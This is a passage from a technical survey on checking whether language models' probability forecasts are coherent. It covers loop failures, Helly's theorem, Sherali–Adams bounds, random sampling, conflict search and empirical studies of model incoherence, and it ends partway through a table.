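Lee's version of the rule shows which long loops can fail. Each link with disagreement probability d contributes at least the smaller of d and 1 − d, and the rule fails only if some odd set gives a total below 1. A ring of ten in which every disagreement probability is between 0.1 and 0.9 can't fail, because the contributions add up to at least 1. The interest-rate example fails because nine of its links are much tighter than that. A model's forecasts aren't random draws, and those for successive dates, rising thresholds or near-synonyms have such tight links. Long loops of these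 questions are therefore worth checking, while long loops of loosely related questions usually are not.

### Loop failures in practice

The best evidence that loops cause real mistakes comes from a different task. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) studied programs that match the vocabularies of different databases. Each vocabulary, called an ontology, lists the concepts in a field. A program compares two ontologies at a time and lists the terms it classifies as equivalent.

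A chain of these matches can lead back to the ontology where it began, but to a different term. Together, the matches then imply that two separate terms in one ontology mean the same thing, even though no single list of matches implies this. In results from 2025, for example, five systems merged "Author" with "Author of paper" this way.

Heng examined all 45 distinct, complete sets of matches that systems had produced for seven ontologies about conferences in an annual evaluation from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 23 (51%; 95% confidence interval 37% to 65%) contained at least one collision that no check on a pair of ontologies could detect, and such collisions appeared every year. In the 2025 results, checking three ontologies at a time caught 78% of such collisions, and detecting the rest required checking longer loops.

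These collisions are warnings rather than strict contradictions, because two terms in one ontology might mean the same thing. Still, they seem to indicate mistakes. In 2025, 41.7% of the matches on the colliding chains were missing from a reference list compiled by experts, compared with 27.0% of other matches. The list is incomplete, so some of the missing matches may be correct.

Heng then gave a language model 40 tasks, each built from real matches and containing a hidden conflict. When one agent saw all the candidate matches, it resolved every conflict. When a separate agent handled each pair of ontologies and Heng merged their answers, nine of the 40 results (22.5%) still contained a collision. Checking each pair found none of these collisions, while checking the whole network found all nine and raised no false alarms on 20 tasks without conflicts. The repair was less precise than the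 detection because every agent on a conflicting chain dropped its own match, which removed 47 matches to fix nine conflicts and slightly reduced overall accuracy.

Heng also planted 600 errors in artificial networks whose links are each labelled "same" or "opposite". Checks on single links caught none of them. Checking all loops of up to three links caught 18%, and checking loops of up to six caught 66%. A better method caught all 600. It follows the links along a tree that reaches every point, works out what the relation between any two points must be, and compares each remaining link with the result. This method is fast, but it depends on every link being a definite relation. With probabilities, the links along the tree don't determine what the other links should be.

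Heng's agents made factual claims and did not give probabilities, so the figures of 23 in 45 and nine in 40 don't estimate how often forecasts fail around a loop. Heng also chose the 40 tasks because each contained a possible conflict. A system could avoid the contradiction by expressing doubt about its matches, but it would have to express a lot of doubt. Suppose three matches connect two terms that are certainly different. The three matches can't all be correct, so their probabilities can add up to at most 2, an average of two thirds. A system that gave each match a probability of 0.9 would still be incoherent.

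The comparison between one agent and several is more relevant to forecasting, because GPT-OSS-120B's coherence also depended on whether it saw the questions together. Neither Paleka and colleagues nor Andrews and Sarkar counted how often a model's forecasts are coherent for every pair of questions but fail around a loop. A tester could measure this by asking a model for the single and pair probabilities in many triangles of closely related questions. The tester would then exclude every triangle in which a pair already fails and apply the four ring inequalities to the rest.

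## How large a subset must be to reveal incoherence

A tester can check somewhat larger groups of questions, such as triples or sets of ten, or check random samples. How close either method comes to catching every contradiction depends mostly on how each contradiction is spread across the questions.

Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win an election. A model that gives each candidate a 0.15 chance is incoherent, because its forecasts add up to 1.5. Any six of the forecasts are coherent, because they add up to only 0.9 and a joint distribution can give the remaining 0.1 to the other four candidates. It takes seven forecasts to reveal the incoherence, because any seven add up to 1.05.

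Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win, and the model gives each a probability of 0.09. The forecasts add up to 0.9, which is too low. But any nine of them are coherent, because they add up to 0.81 and the tenth candidate could have the remaining 0.19. Only a check on all ten finds the error. Forecasts that are slightly too high can be just as hard to catch. At 0.11 each, any nine add up to 0.99, which is still coherent, while all ten add up to 1.1.

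A tester can split the large check into smaller ones by also asking for the probability that the winner is among the first two candidates, the first three, and so on up to the first nine. Each check then needs at most three forecasts. For example, the probability for the first three must equal the probability for the first two plus that of the third candidate. If the model still gives every candidate 0.09, at least one of the nine checks must fail. But the model could spread the missing 0.1 evenly, so that each check is off by only about 0.011. All nine would then pass at the threshold Paleka and colleagues use. The check on all ten candidates would also pass, but its profit of about 0.006 is still many times the profit from any of the small checks.

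### A limit from Helly's theorem

Helly's theorem limits how large the smallest incoherent group can be. If every two of several intervals on a line overlap, then all of them share a point. In a plane, several convex shapes (shapes without dents or holes) all share a point if every three of them do. In d dimensions, convex shapes all share a point if every d + 1 of them do.

With N atoms, a joint distribution consists of N weights that add up to 1. Any N − 1 of the weights determine the last one, so the distributions form a shape with N − 1 dimensions. Each forecast is consistent only with the distributions that give its event the stated probability. These form a convex set, because any mixture of two distributions that give an event probability 0.3 also gives it 0.3. A group of forecasts is coherent when their sets have a distribution in common. Since the sets are convex and lie in N − 1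 dimensions, Helly's theorem implies that any incoherent collection of forecasts contains an incoherent group of N or fewer.

The ten-candidate example has ten atoms, and when each candidate is forecast at 0.09, only the full set of ten forecasts is incoherent. This example reaches the bound, so no smaller bound based only on the number of atoms is possible.

For 30 unconnected questions, the bound is over a billion, far more forecasts than anyone would collect. Even when the bound is low, the tester doesn't know which group to check, and a hundred forecasts contain about 17 trillion groups of ten.

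### Ever larger local checks

Researchers in optimization have studied a systematic series of local checks called the Sherali–Adams hierarchy. At level r, the tester looks for a joint distribution for every group of up to r questions, and any two of these distributions must agree on the questions they share. *Sparsest Cut on Bounded Treewidth Graphs* (2013) gives the standard proof that such a collection is equivalent to a solution of the hierarchy's linear program. Since r limits the number of questions rather than forecasts, a group of three questions may involve six or seven forecasts.

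Level r is stricter than checking each group of r questions separately, because the groups must also agree with each other. For example, the distributions for A, B, C, D and for A, B, C, E must give the same chance that A, B and C all happen, even if the forecaster never gave that probability. Forecasts that pass level r also pass every separate check on r questions. With n questions, level n tests the whole set.

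Forecasts can pass every level except the last. Suppose a model gives each of ten candidates a 0.11 chance of winning and zero chance that any two both win. For any nine candidates, the tester can use a distribution in which each wins with probability 0.11 and there is a 0.01 chance that none of them wins. These distributions agree on every overlap, so the forecasts pass level nine. They fail level ten because the ten candidates' chances add up to 1.1, which is more than 1. This incoherence is mild, since lowering each candidate's chance by 0.01 would remove it.

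*Integrality Gaps for Sherali–Adams Relaxations* (Charikar, Makarychev and Makarychev, 2009) shows that much worse incoherence can also pass checks at high levels. In forecasting terms, its example is a large random network of yes/no questions, each linked to a limited number of others. For every link, the forecaster gives the probability that the two answers differ. However the questions turn out, the answers differ on at most slightly more than half of the links.

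Even so, the forecaster can give every link a probability of 0.99 and pass every check on groups of up to about n^γ questions, where γ is a small positive number. Under any joint distribution, the average probability of the links is at most about 0.51, so the forecasts would have to fall by about 0.48 on average to become coherent.

The construction places the questions in a group as points on a sphere, with linked questions almost opposite each other. A random plane through the centre then splits the sphere, and the questions on one side get the answer "yes". The probability that two points fall on different sides is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees, so a probability of 0.99 requires an angle of 178.2 degrees. The distances between the points depend only on the network, so questions shared by two overlapping groups have the same arrangement, and therefore the same distribution,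 in both. Every small group can be placed on a sphere at these distances, but the whole network cannot.

Small groups are coherent because they contain few loops, and those loops are long. Without loops, the two answers on every link can differ. A long loop with an odd number of links needs only one link where the answers match. The whole network has so many overlapping loops that the answers must match on nearly half of its links.

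The group size, n^γ, grows without limit as the network grows, but γ shrinks as the forecasts approach 1. A tester therefore can't use the theorem to work out how large a group would be enough to check among 100 questions. For some rules that connect several questions at once, Benabbas, Georgiou and colleagues (2012) proved that the gap remains after a number of levels proportional to n, even in a hierarchy with an extra condition on the whole set. Checks on a fixed fraction of the questions can therefore miss a large contradiction.

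Other tests can still find the incoherence easily. In a random network where each question has many links, the eigenvalues of the table of links give a quick proof that the answers to linked questions can't differ on much more than half of the links. This calculation uses the whole network but doesn't list the atoms.

### When random samples are enough

Small samples are much better at revealing incoherence if the forecasts cover a large share of all pairs and the incoherence is spread across them. Suppose a model gives each of 100 questions a 0.5 probability of "yes" and gives every pair a 0.6 probability of having different answers. If k answers are "yes", then k × (100 − k) pairs differ, which is at most 2,500 of the 4,950 pairs, or 50.5%. The forecasts imply that 60% of pairs differ on average, so they are far from coherent.

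The forecasts for any six of these questions are coherent, because choosing three of the six at random to be "yes" makes 9 of the 15 pairs differ, or 60%. With seven questions, at most 12 of the 21 pairs can differ, or 57%, so the forecasts for any seven are incoherent. A tester needs 28 forecasts to find the contradiction, out of 5,050 in the full set. Smaller incoherence takes a larger sample to detect. If the model had given each pair 0.51 instead, any 51 questions would reveal the incoherence, but no smaller set would.

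Alon, Fernandez de la Vega and colleagues, in *Random Sampling and Approximation of MAX-CSP Problems*, proved that a random sample of questions can be used to estimate the largest number of constraints one atom can satisfy. There are n yes/no questions, and each constraint involves r of them. The method picks q questions at random, finds the largest number of constraints that can hold together among those questions alone, and multiplies that number by n^r / q^r. With high probability, the result is within εn^r of the true maximum. The required q depends on the tolerance, ε, but not on n. For constraints on pairs of questions, q is proportional to 1/ε⁴. A later version, *Random sampling and approximation of MAX-CSPs*, gives log(1/ε)/ε⁴ for any fixed r.

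The same method applies to forecasts if we add up the model's probabilities that the answers in each pair differ. Under any joint distribution, this total is at most the largest number of pairs that differ in a single atom. If the model's total exceeds that maximum by a fixed share of n², a large enough random sample will probably show an excess too, because the total and the maximum shrink in about the same proportion.

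The tolerance is a share of n², so the result is useful only if the number of pairs grows as n². If each question is linked to ten others, the network has 5n pairs. With ε = 0.01 and more than 500 questions, the tolerance is larger than the total number of pairs, so the estimate is uninformative.

Yuichi Yoshida and Yuan Zhou proved in 2014 that moderately high levels of the Sherali–Adams hierarchy are also enough in dense cases. To turn local distributions into a joint one, they pick up to l questions at random, draw answers from the local distribution for those questions, and update the probabilities of all the other questions. If many pairs were still strongly related, drawing a few more answers would remove a lot of uncertainty. The total uncertainty is limited, so after enough draws most pairs are nearly independent. They then draw an answer to each remaining question separately. The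 result is a real joint distribution whose probabilities for pairs are close to the forecasts on average.

*A Birthday Repetition Theorem and Complexity of Approximating Dense CSPs* (Manurangsi and Raghavendra, 2016) restates the bound. For pairs of yes/no questions, the average dependence remaining after l draws is at most about 6.2/(lΔ). If the forecasts count equally, Δ is roughly the share of all pairs that they cover. Bringing the average error in a pair's probabilities below 0.1 takes about 310 draws if the forecasts cover every pair, and about 3,100 if they cover a tenth of the pairs. These numbers don't increase with n, but they are far too large to help with a set of 100 questions. The bound also limits only the average error, so a few pairs could still be badly wrong.

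Better methods generally need density too. In *Sub-exponential Approximation Schemes for CSPs*, Fotakis, Lampis and Paschos (2016) studied problems with n questions where each constraint involves k of them and the number of constraints grows only as n^(k − 1). For pairs, this means a fixed average number of constraints per question. They showed that, if the exponential time hypothesis is true, no method much faster than exhaustive search can get closer than a fixed ratio to the best answer in every such case. The hypothesis is a widely held conjecture about how long satisfiability problems take to solve.

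Most forecasting tests are sparse. Paleka and colleagues started with 2,863 base questions, which form about 4.1 million pairs, and checked well under 1% of those pairs. The theorems on dense sets therefore don't guarantee that the unchecked pairs and loops are coherent.

### One bad triple among 100 questions

Random samples also often miss incoherence that is concentrated in one place. Suppose that only one triple among 100 questions is incoherent, like the three bills. The questions form 161,700 triples, so a tester who draws one at random has a 1 in 161,700 chance of finding it, and larger samples improve the odds slowly.

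| Questions in the random sample | Pair forecasts needed | Chance that the sample contains the bad triple |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.0006% |
| 10 | 45 | 0.07% |
| 30 | 435 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 1,225 | 12% |
| 80 | 3,160 | 51% |
| 100 | 4,950 | 100% |

Checking every triple is quite practical for 100 questions. It requires all 4,950 pair forecasts and the 100 single-question forecasts, and a computer can then quickly apply the four ring inequalities to all 161,700 triples. Collecting the forecasts takes much more work than the arithmetic, but 5,050 is only about a third of the number that Paleka and colleagues collected from most models.

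Random triples are more useful for estimating how common such contradictions are. If 1% of all triples were contradictory, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A tester who finds none in 300 can be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but there could still be up to about 1,600 contradictory triples among the 161,700.

### Searching for the conflict

A tester who already knows that the whole set is incoherent can find the bad triple much faster by using each result to choose the next test. The tester numbers the questions from 1 to 100 and looks for the shortest incoherent run that starts at question 1. Each test halves the range of possible endpoints, so this takes at most seven tests. The last question in that run must belong to the bad triple. The tester keeps this question in every later test and searches the earlier questions in the same way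 for the second member of the triple, then the third, which brings the total to at most 21 tests.

He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, use this kind of search on factual claims. They designed their method, QXR, for systems that combine statements from many documents, where every pair of statements may be compatible even though the whole collection is not. QXR uses a language model to judge whether a group of claims is consistent. If the model finds the group inconsistent, an existing algorithm called QuickXplain splits it in half and tests the parts. If neither half is inconsistent alone, the algorithm keeps one half as background while it shrinks the other, then does the reverse. QXR then deletes a small set of claims that includes at least one from each conflict, and repeats the process until the model finds no more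 conflicts.

With a perfect judge, the number of queries needed to find a conflict among k of N claims grows at most in proportion to k log N. He and colleagues also prove that if one unknown group of k claims causes the conflict, some cases need at least as many queries as log₂ of the number of possible groups, because each yes/no answer can at best halve the number remaining. For three claims among 100, this minimum is 18 queries. Comparing every pair would take 4,950 queries and could still miss the conflict.

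The proof that pairwise checks are not enough uses a colouring problem like the one behind the hardness of testing coherence. For example, if ten meetings must take place on nine days, at least two must share a day, so the 45 claims that each pair of meetings is on different days can't all be true. Pairwise checks would miss this because any two of the claims can be true together. Checking as many as 44 claims at once would miss it too, because the two meetings in the omitted claim could share a day.

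In another of their examples, a single claim can decide whether the whole set is consistent. A chain of claims states whether each yes/no variable is the same as the next or different from it, and a final claim states that the last variable equals the first. As in any ring of yes/no questions, the claims are consistent if and only if the number of "different" claims is even, so changing any one claim from "same" to "different" changes whether the set is consistent. A judge who reads all the claims but loses track of one could easily get the answer wrong.

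He and colleagues compared QXR with asking a model to pick the largest consistent set in a single step, using groups of about 30 claims from two fact-checking datasets, VitaminC and FEVER. On VitaminC, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the valid claims in a single step and 97% with QXR. On FEVER, it kept 98% in a single step and 96% with QXR. Each contradiction planted in the VitaminC groups involved only two claims, so the VitaminC results show that the search helps models keep valid claims but don't show whether it finds conflicts that pairwise checks miss. The judges can also make mistakes. A model might label a group inconsistent but accept a larger group that contains it, which would mislead the search.

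This last problem does not arise for probabilities if a linear program checks their coherence. Its answers are exact, and the arbitrage profit never falls as forecasts are added to a group, so the tester can also search for groups whose profit exceeds some threshold. But the stakes in the Dutch book already identify a group of forecasts that conflict, so a separate search is useful mainly for finding a smaller group or when a language model does the checking.

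The search also depends on a successful test of a large set, usually the whole set, which can be difficult for the same reasons that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete. Nor does the search reduce the number of forecasts the tester must collect. He and colleagues start with claims that someone has already written, but a tester must ask for all 5,050 probabilities before searching among them.

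Deleting forecasts is often a poor way to repair them. Suppose exactly one of ten candidates will win, and each is given a 0.09 chance. Removing any one forecast makes the other nine coherent, but there is no basis in the numbers for choosing which to remove. Raising all ten by 0.01 brings the total to 1 and keeps a forecast for every candidate.

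## What kinds of incoherence language models show

The cognitive scientists Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths published an early test of language models' coherence in 2024. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports that they checked rules of probability on events described in the prompt, and that the models' answers broke the rules in some of the same ways as people's do. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) notes that each test involved only two events. Two events can't form a loop, so such a test couldn't find a contradiction like the one in the forecasts about the three bills. Later studies compared more answers at a time, so they could find other kinds of incoherence.

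### Two questions, in separate chats or in one

Filbry and colleagues tested three rules using questions from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events. Two of them, extensionality and normalization, are the Paraphrase and Negation checks under other names. The third, monotonicity, is that the probability must not rise as a threshold becomes harder to reach. They used ten scenarios for each rule, with six thresholds in each monotonicity scenario.

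Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen2.5 32B each answered every question in a new chat, then answered them all again in a single chat where the model could see its earlier answers. In separate chats, Gemini gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it wouldn't. It also gave Nvidia's share price an 80% chance of closing below $150 at some point in 2026, but a 90% chance of closing below $140.

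In separate chats, almost every model broke almost every rule in more than half of the scenarios. In a single chat, Gemini failed only three of the 30 scenarios and Gemma failed one. The models could evidently apply these rules when they could see the related answers.

The exact failure rates are less reliable than this contrast. The test counted any deviation as a failure, however small, and some of the pairs don't have the intended logical relation. One pair treats courts "blocking" restrictions on postal ballots as the same event as courts "striking down" those restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Another treats Elon Musk being removed as head of Tesla as the opposite of his still being in the job, but he could also leave by resigning. With only ten scenarios per rule, one bad pair can change a failure rate by ten percentage points.

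### Ten questions about three labels

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) made the logical relations explicit by telling the model that exactly one of three labels applied to each item. The items were 100 sentence pairs and 60 medical research questions. For each label, they asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. In a tenth question, they asked the model to choose among all three labels.

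They tested Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They calculated Qwen's probabilities from how likely it was to begin its answer with "yes" or "no". The table shows the average size of the errors.

| Rule | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| P(A), P(B) and P(C) add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
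| P(B or C) equals P(B) + P(C) | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "Not A" and "B or C" get the same probability | 0.060 | 0.106 |
| The yes/no question and the three-way choice give A the same probability | 0.091 | 0.131 |

Much of Jev's incoherence came from giving labels probabilities that were too high on average. The probabilities of the three labels should average 1/3, but Jev's averaged 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. Adding all three counts this error three times, which accounts for the 0.141 in the table, while adding the probabilities of a label and its negation counts it only once.

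Two errors can also cancel. Jev's probabilities for "B or C" were 0.043 too low on average, so P(A) + P(B or C) averaged 1.004. A tester who checked only that average would have missed both errors.

Each check uses at most three answers, but if all the checks hold, the full set of ten answers is coherent, because the probabilities of the three labels form a joint distribution that matches the other seven answers. A test of the full set could still measure the amount of incoherence differently, but for answers with exactly Jev's average errors it would give the same result as the three-label sum. A bettor with one unit to stake could guarantee a profit of 0.047 using either the full set or the three labels, compared with 0.027 using only a label and its negation.

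How the researchers obtained the probabilities also affected the direction of the error. Qwen's first-word probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 0.74 on average, instead of 1. When Qwen wrote its probabilities out as numbers, they added up to 1.05.

Jev's average negation error was still 0.064 when all ten questions were asked in one request. In contrast, Filbry and colleagues found that asking questions in the same chat greatly reduced failures. Jev's design isn't public, so it is unclear whether the model can use one answer when it gives another.

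### A category and its labels

*Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (Joy, 2026) covers a larger group of answers. It tested Jev and Laya, an open model with about 421 million parameters, on 2,500 short texts from three datasets. One dataset sorts customer requests into 150 specific labels, 15 in each of ten categories.

For each text, Joy asked for the probability of every category, then of every label. For each category, Joy also asked the model to assume that the category was correct and choose among its labels. The two models answered 72,000 questions in all. If the answers are coherent, each category's probability equals the sum of its labels' probabilities, and each label's probability equals the category's probability times the label's probability within that category.

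The probabilities for any single question always added up to 1, apart from rounding, but answers to different questions often disagreed. On the customer requests, Jev would have had to move an average of 35% of its probability between categories to make its category answers match its label answers. Its averages on the other two datasets were 22% and 26%, and Laya's ranged from 42% to 69%.

A check on category totals can miss conflicts in the label probabilities. Suppose a model gives two labels in one category probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 when asked directly, but its answers to the category question and the follow-up imply 0.1 and 0.3. The category total is 0.4 both times, so the check finds no conflict. Joy shows that the disagreement between label probabilities is always at least as large as the disagreement between category totals.

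Some of the disagreement may not be incoherence. For "can you help me pay my electricity bill", Jev gave the correct label, "pay bill", a probability of 1. The dataset puts this label under banking, but Jev gave banking a probability of zero and favoured "utility". The category question didn't list the labels in each category, so "utility" could be a reasonable answer for an electricity bill. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by stating in every question how the labels were related.

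The choice of route also affected decisions. Combining the category answers with the follow-ups lowered Jev's accuracy on the customer requests from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%.

### Reasoning about a hidden cause

Potash tested whether models could combine probabilities correctly when an outcome depends on something they have to infer. In one example, several news sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. A source can be careful or careless, and the model sees how often each source's past reports were correct.

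The correct probability that one of the sources, the Vigoum Gazette, is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The law of total probability gives the overall chance of closure as the weighted average:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

In this test, the model gives each of these probabilities in a separate session, and its direct answer is compared with the average calculated from its other answers. The ExpEvidence check is based on the rule that the two should match. A test that used fewer answers would detect much less incoherence. Without the 0.374, for example, any chance of closure from about 3% to 77% would be consistent with the remaining answers.

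There were four kinds of problem:

- judging a claim from the reports of several sources
- working out which of three faults a machine has from an inspection log
- predicting the effect of an action from a table of counts
- judging a claim made up of several linked factual statements, with invented names so that the model could not rely on memory

Some problems stated every probability, while others used only words such as "usually". All had an exact correct answer, so Potash could measure coherence separately from accuracy.

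Gaps are in log-odds, where a probability p becomes log[p/(1 − p)]. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, but fewer points near 0 or 100%. Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The table shows their average gaps, along with two other measures that the next subsection explains.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap (95% confidence interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|
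| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 0.50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 0.64 |

For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the average gap was less than 2 percentage points.

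The same models passed nearly all the simpler checks. Their probabilities for the possible hidden causes typically summed to within 0.02 of 1. Their predictions about the effects of actions also matched their own calculations, with two exceptions on the same problem. In one, DeepSeek answered 67%, the proportion of slowly charged batteries that had kept their capacity. It should have adjusted for the production line the batteries came from, which gives 60.5%, and it had given correct values for every part of that adjustment.

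Vague wording doesn't fully explain the failures. On fault diagnosis described only in words, the average gap was 0.08 for Gemini and 0.11 for Haiku. The gap was 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku on linked factual statements described in words, where the models had to combine more uncertain steps.

Longer reasoning didn't seem to help. DeepSeek used about 16,900 tokens of reasoning per answer and GPT-6.1 Sol about 400, yet GPT-6.1 Sol had the smaller average gap. When a model reasoned for longer about one wording of a problem than another, its answers were no more coherent on average.

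### Noise and persistent incoherence

A model may break a rule because its answers change with the question's wording, or because they conflict in much the same way every time. To tell these causes apart, Potash asked some questions in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

Suppose the gaps on one problem are 0.3, 0 and −0.3 in the three wordings. They average zero, so there is no sign of a lasting conflict. On another problem the gaps are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so the direct answer is too high in every wording.

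The calculation estimates the variance between wordings, σ², from all the repeated problems. It then averages the three gaps for each problem and squares the result. The mean of these squares still includes some noise, because an average of three noisy numbers has a variance of σ²/3. Subtracting that gives

(persistent gap)² = mean of (average gap for each problem)² − σ²/3,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. If every problem had gaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, σ² would be 0.01 and the persistent gap would be √(0.09 − 0.0033), or about 0.29. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, so a few bad failures can make the persistent gap larger than the average gap, as happened with DeepSeek.

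Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, 0.26, but Gemini's persistent gap was 0.28 and GLM's was 0.11. Averaging over wordings should therefore help GLM more, though someone who asks GLM each question only once still gets an average gap of 0.26. The persistent gaps are uncertain because they come from only 83 repeated tests. Opus's estimate, for example, is zero, but its interval extends to 0.14.

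Noise can create a violation even when a model's usual answers are coherent. If a model usually answers 0.50 to both a question and its opposite, but both answers happen to come out 0.04 higher, they add up to 1.08 instead of 1. Averaging the sizes of the errors doesn't remove this effect, because errors in either direction count as violations. Li and colleagues asked Jev every question twice to see how much its answers varied. They estimated that a coherent model with the same variation would have an average negation error of 0.013, about a fifth of Jev's 0.064.

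Noise can also hide a violation. If a model's usual answers are both 0.54, but noise lowers each by 0.04, they add up to exactly 1.

What counts as noise depends on what the tester changes. In Joy's test, sending Jev an identical request again moved an average of 2% to 4% of its probability between labels, while listing the labels in a different order moved 6% to 17%. A test that never changed the order would make any error caused by the order look persistent.

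### Passing checks by being nearly certain

Near-certain answers can also hide incoherence. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a model's confidence in its answers to factual questions in three ways. They asked it to state a probability that its answer was correct, calculated the probability that it would label the answer "true", and sampled 16 answers to see how often it gave the same one. Most of their results come from a Qwen reasoning model with 30 billion parameters.

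When the model stated its confidence, it was almost always near 100%. This made some checks easy to pass, since 1 equals 1 × 1. On two-step questions, the model's stated confidence in the full answer was higher than its stated confidence in the second step given the correct first step only 4.9% of the time, compared with 31.0% when confidence was measured by sampling.

Matta and colleagues also checked whether the model's stated probabilities for the different answers it had given to a question added up to 1. The totals were off by an average of 5.06, which can happen only if the model is very confident in many competing answers. Sampling passes this check automatically because it measures the share of samples that give each answer, and those shares add up to 1.

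The 31% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model is asked where a film's director was born. If it is 90% sure the director is a particular French woman, it could be 90% confident in "France". If it then learns that the director is someone it knows little about, it can sensibly become less confident about the birthplace. This is consistent with the laws of probability, but the test counts it as a violation. The same problem affects the test of whether the confidence in the full answer equals the product of the confidence in each step.

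Sampling adds noise as well. If a model gives its most common answer half the time on both the full question and the second step, 16 samples of each will make it look more confident on the full question about 43% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that the violations they found are not sampling noise, because the model's sensitivity to paraphrases increased as they took more samples. But testing sensitivity to paraphrases is a different check from comparing the full question with the second step.

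In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, another version of this work, Matta, Naphade and Zou also trained a model by penalizing it for answers that a bettor could exploit. The penalty made the model more coherent than training on Brier scores did, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training set.

### Probabilities inside the model

A model's written answer may differ from the information it holds internally. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Samantha Dies, Branden Fitelson and Tina Eliassi-Rad therefore used probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. They studied 12 open-weight models from 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

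The statements were about the locations of cities, the medical uses of drugs, and the definitions of words. For each statement, the probe gave probabilities that it was true, false or neither. "Neither" was for statements about invented things, such as a city that doesn't exist. Another probe did the same for conditionals of the form "Given x, P".

Under the logic they adopted, the conditional is "neither" when x is false, and otherwise takes the value of P. Suppose P is certainly true, and x has a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being false. The conditional must then have a 70% chance of being true and a 30% chance of being "neither". If the probe gave it 90% and 10% instead, no distribution over P and x would fit all of these probabilities.

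In every combination of model and subject, at most 0.21% of the pairs were exactly coherent. This low rate makes the incoherence look worse than it is, because when P is almost certainly true or false, the rules allow only a tiny range of values for the conditional, and even a small measurement error breaks them. The median change needed to make the probabilities coherent was 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for drugs and 0.062 for words.

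These figures depend on the probes as well as the models. The researchers trained the conditional probe on examples labelled according to the same logic, so some of the coherence they measured may come from the probe's training.

### Why these tests can't find conflicts around a loop

The next table compares the studies, along with Andrews and Sarkar's whole-set test.

| Study | Size of check | Models | Source of the probabilities | Result |
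|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filbry and colleagues | Two answers, or six for thresholds | 3 language models | Stated, in separate chats or one chat | Mostly above 50% failures in separate chats; far fewer in one chat |
| Li and colleagues | Two or three answers | Jev and Qwen3.8-27B | Jev's own output; Qwen's first word or stated number | Jev's average error was 0.064 on negation and 0.141 on three labels |
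| Joy | All the labels and categories for one text | Jev and Laya | The models' own output | 22% to 69% of probability in different categories |
| Potash | Five answers, or seven with three possible causes | 7 language models | Stated, in separate sessions | Average gaps of 0.08 to 0.37 log-odds |
| Matta and colleagues | Two or three confidence scores, or all the sampled answers to a question | Mainly one 30-billion-parameter Qwen model | Stated, calculated or sampled | 4.9% or 31.0% apparent violations on two-step questions, depending on the method |
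| *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* | Two statements and a conditional | 12 open-weight models | Probes | Median corrections of 0.015 to 0.062 |
| Andrews and Sarkar | The whole set, with at least 14 answers | 15 language models | Stated, mostly in separate sessions | Average arbitrage profits of 0.0021 to 0.1994 |

A check can compare many answers and still be unable to find a conflict around a loop. Joy compared up to 150 labels, but they were all possible answers to one question. Potash's problems with linked statements connect a claim to two hidden facts, but no question covers those two facts together, so the questions form a chain. If a model passes the check on both links, some joint distribution fits all of its answers.

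The probe study contains loops, because the researchers measured the conditionals between every two of any three statements that a model appeared to believe. They tested each pair separately, so a conflict among all three would not have appeared in their results. To look for such conflicts, they could compare the correction that three statements need as a group with the corrections that each pair needs. Too few pairs were exactly coherent for them to set aside the pairs that failed and examine the rest.

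None of these studies, nor any other found in a limited search, runs both small checks and a whole-set test on the same looped questions and reports what only the whole-set test finds. Such a study would also have to deal with noise, because testing a triangle combines six answers, one for each of three yes/no questions and one for each pair. If each answer varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, the sum of the three single probabilities minus the three pair probabilities has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The forecasts about the bills exceed the limit by 0.2, which would be hard to explain by chance in one triangle. But a tester who searched all 161,700 triangles among 100 questions would probably find some that failed only because of noise. Repeating the questions from the failed triangles in several new wordings would show which conflicts remain.

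## Whether coherent forecasts are more accurate

A coherence test would be much more useful if the models that did well on it also tended to be accurate. Four studies have measured this relationship. In the table, a positive correlation means that less coherent forecasts tended to be less accurate, and 1 is the highest possible value.

| Study | What the correlation compares | Number compared | Correlation |
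|---|---|---|---|
| Paleka and colleagues | A forecaster's average violation on one check and its Brier score | Forecasters built on eight models | −0.36 to 0.92, by the profit measure |
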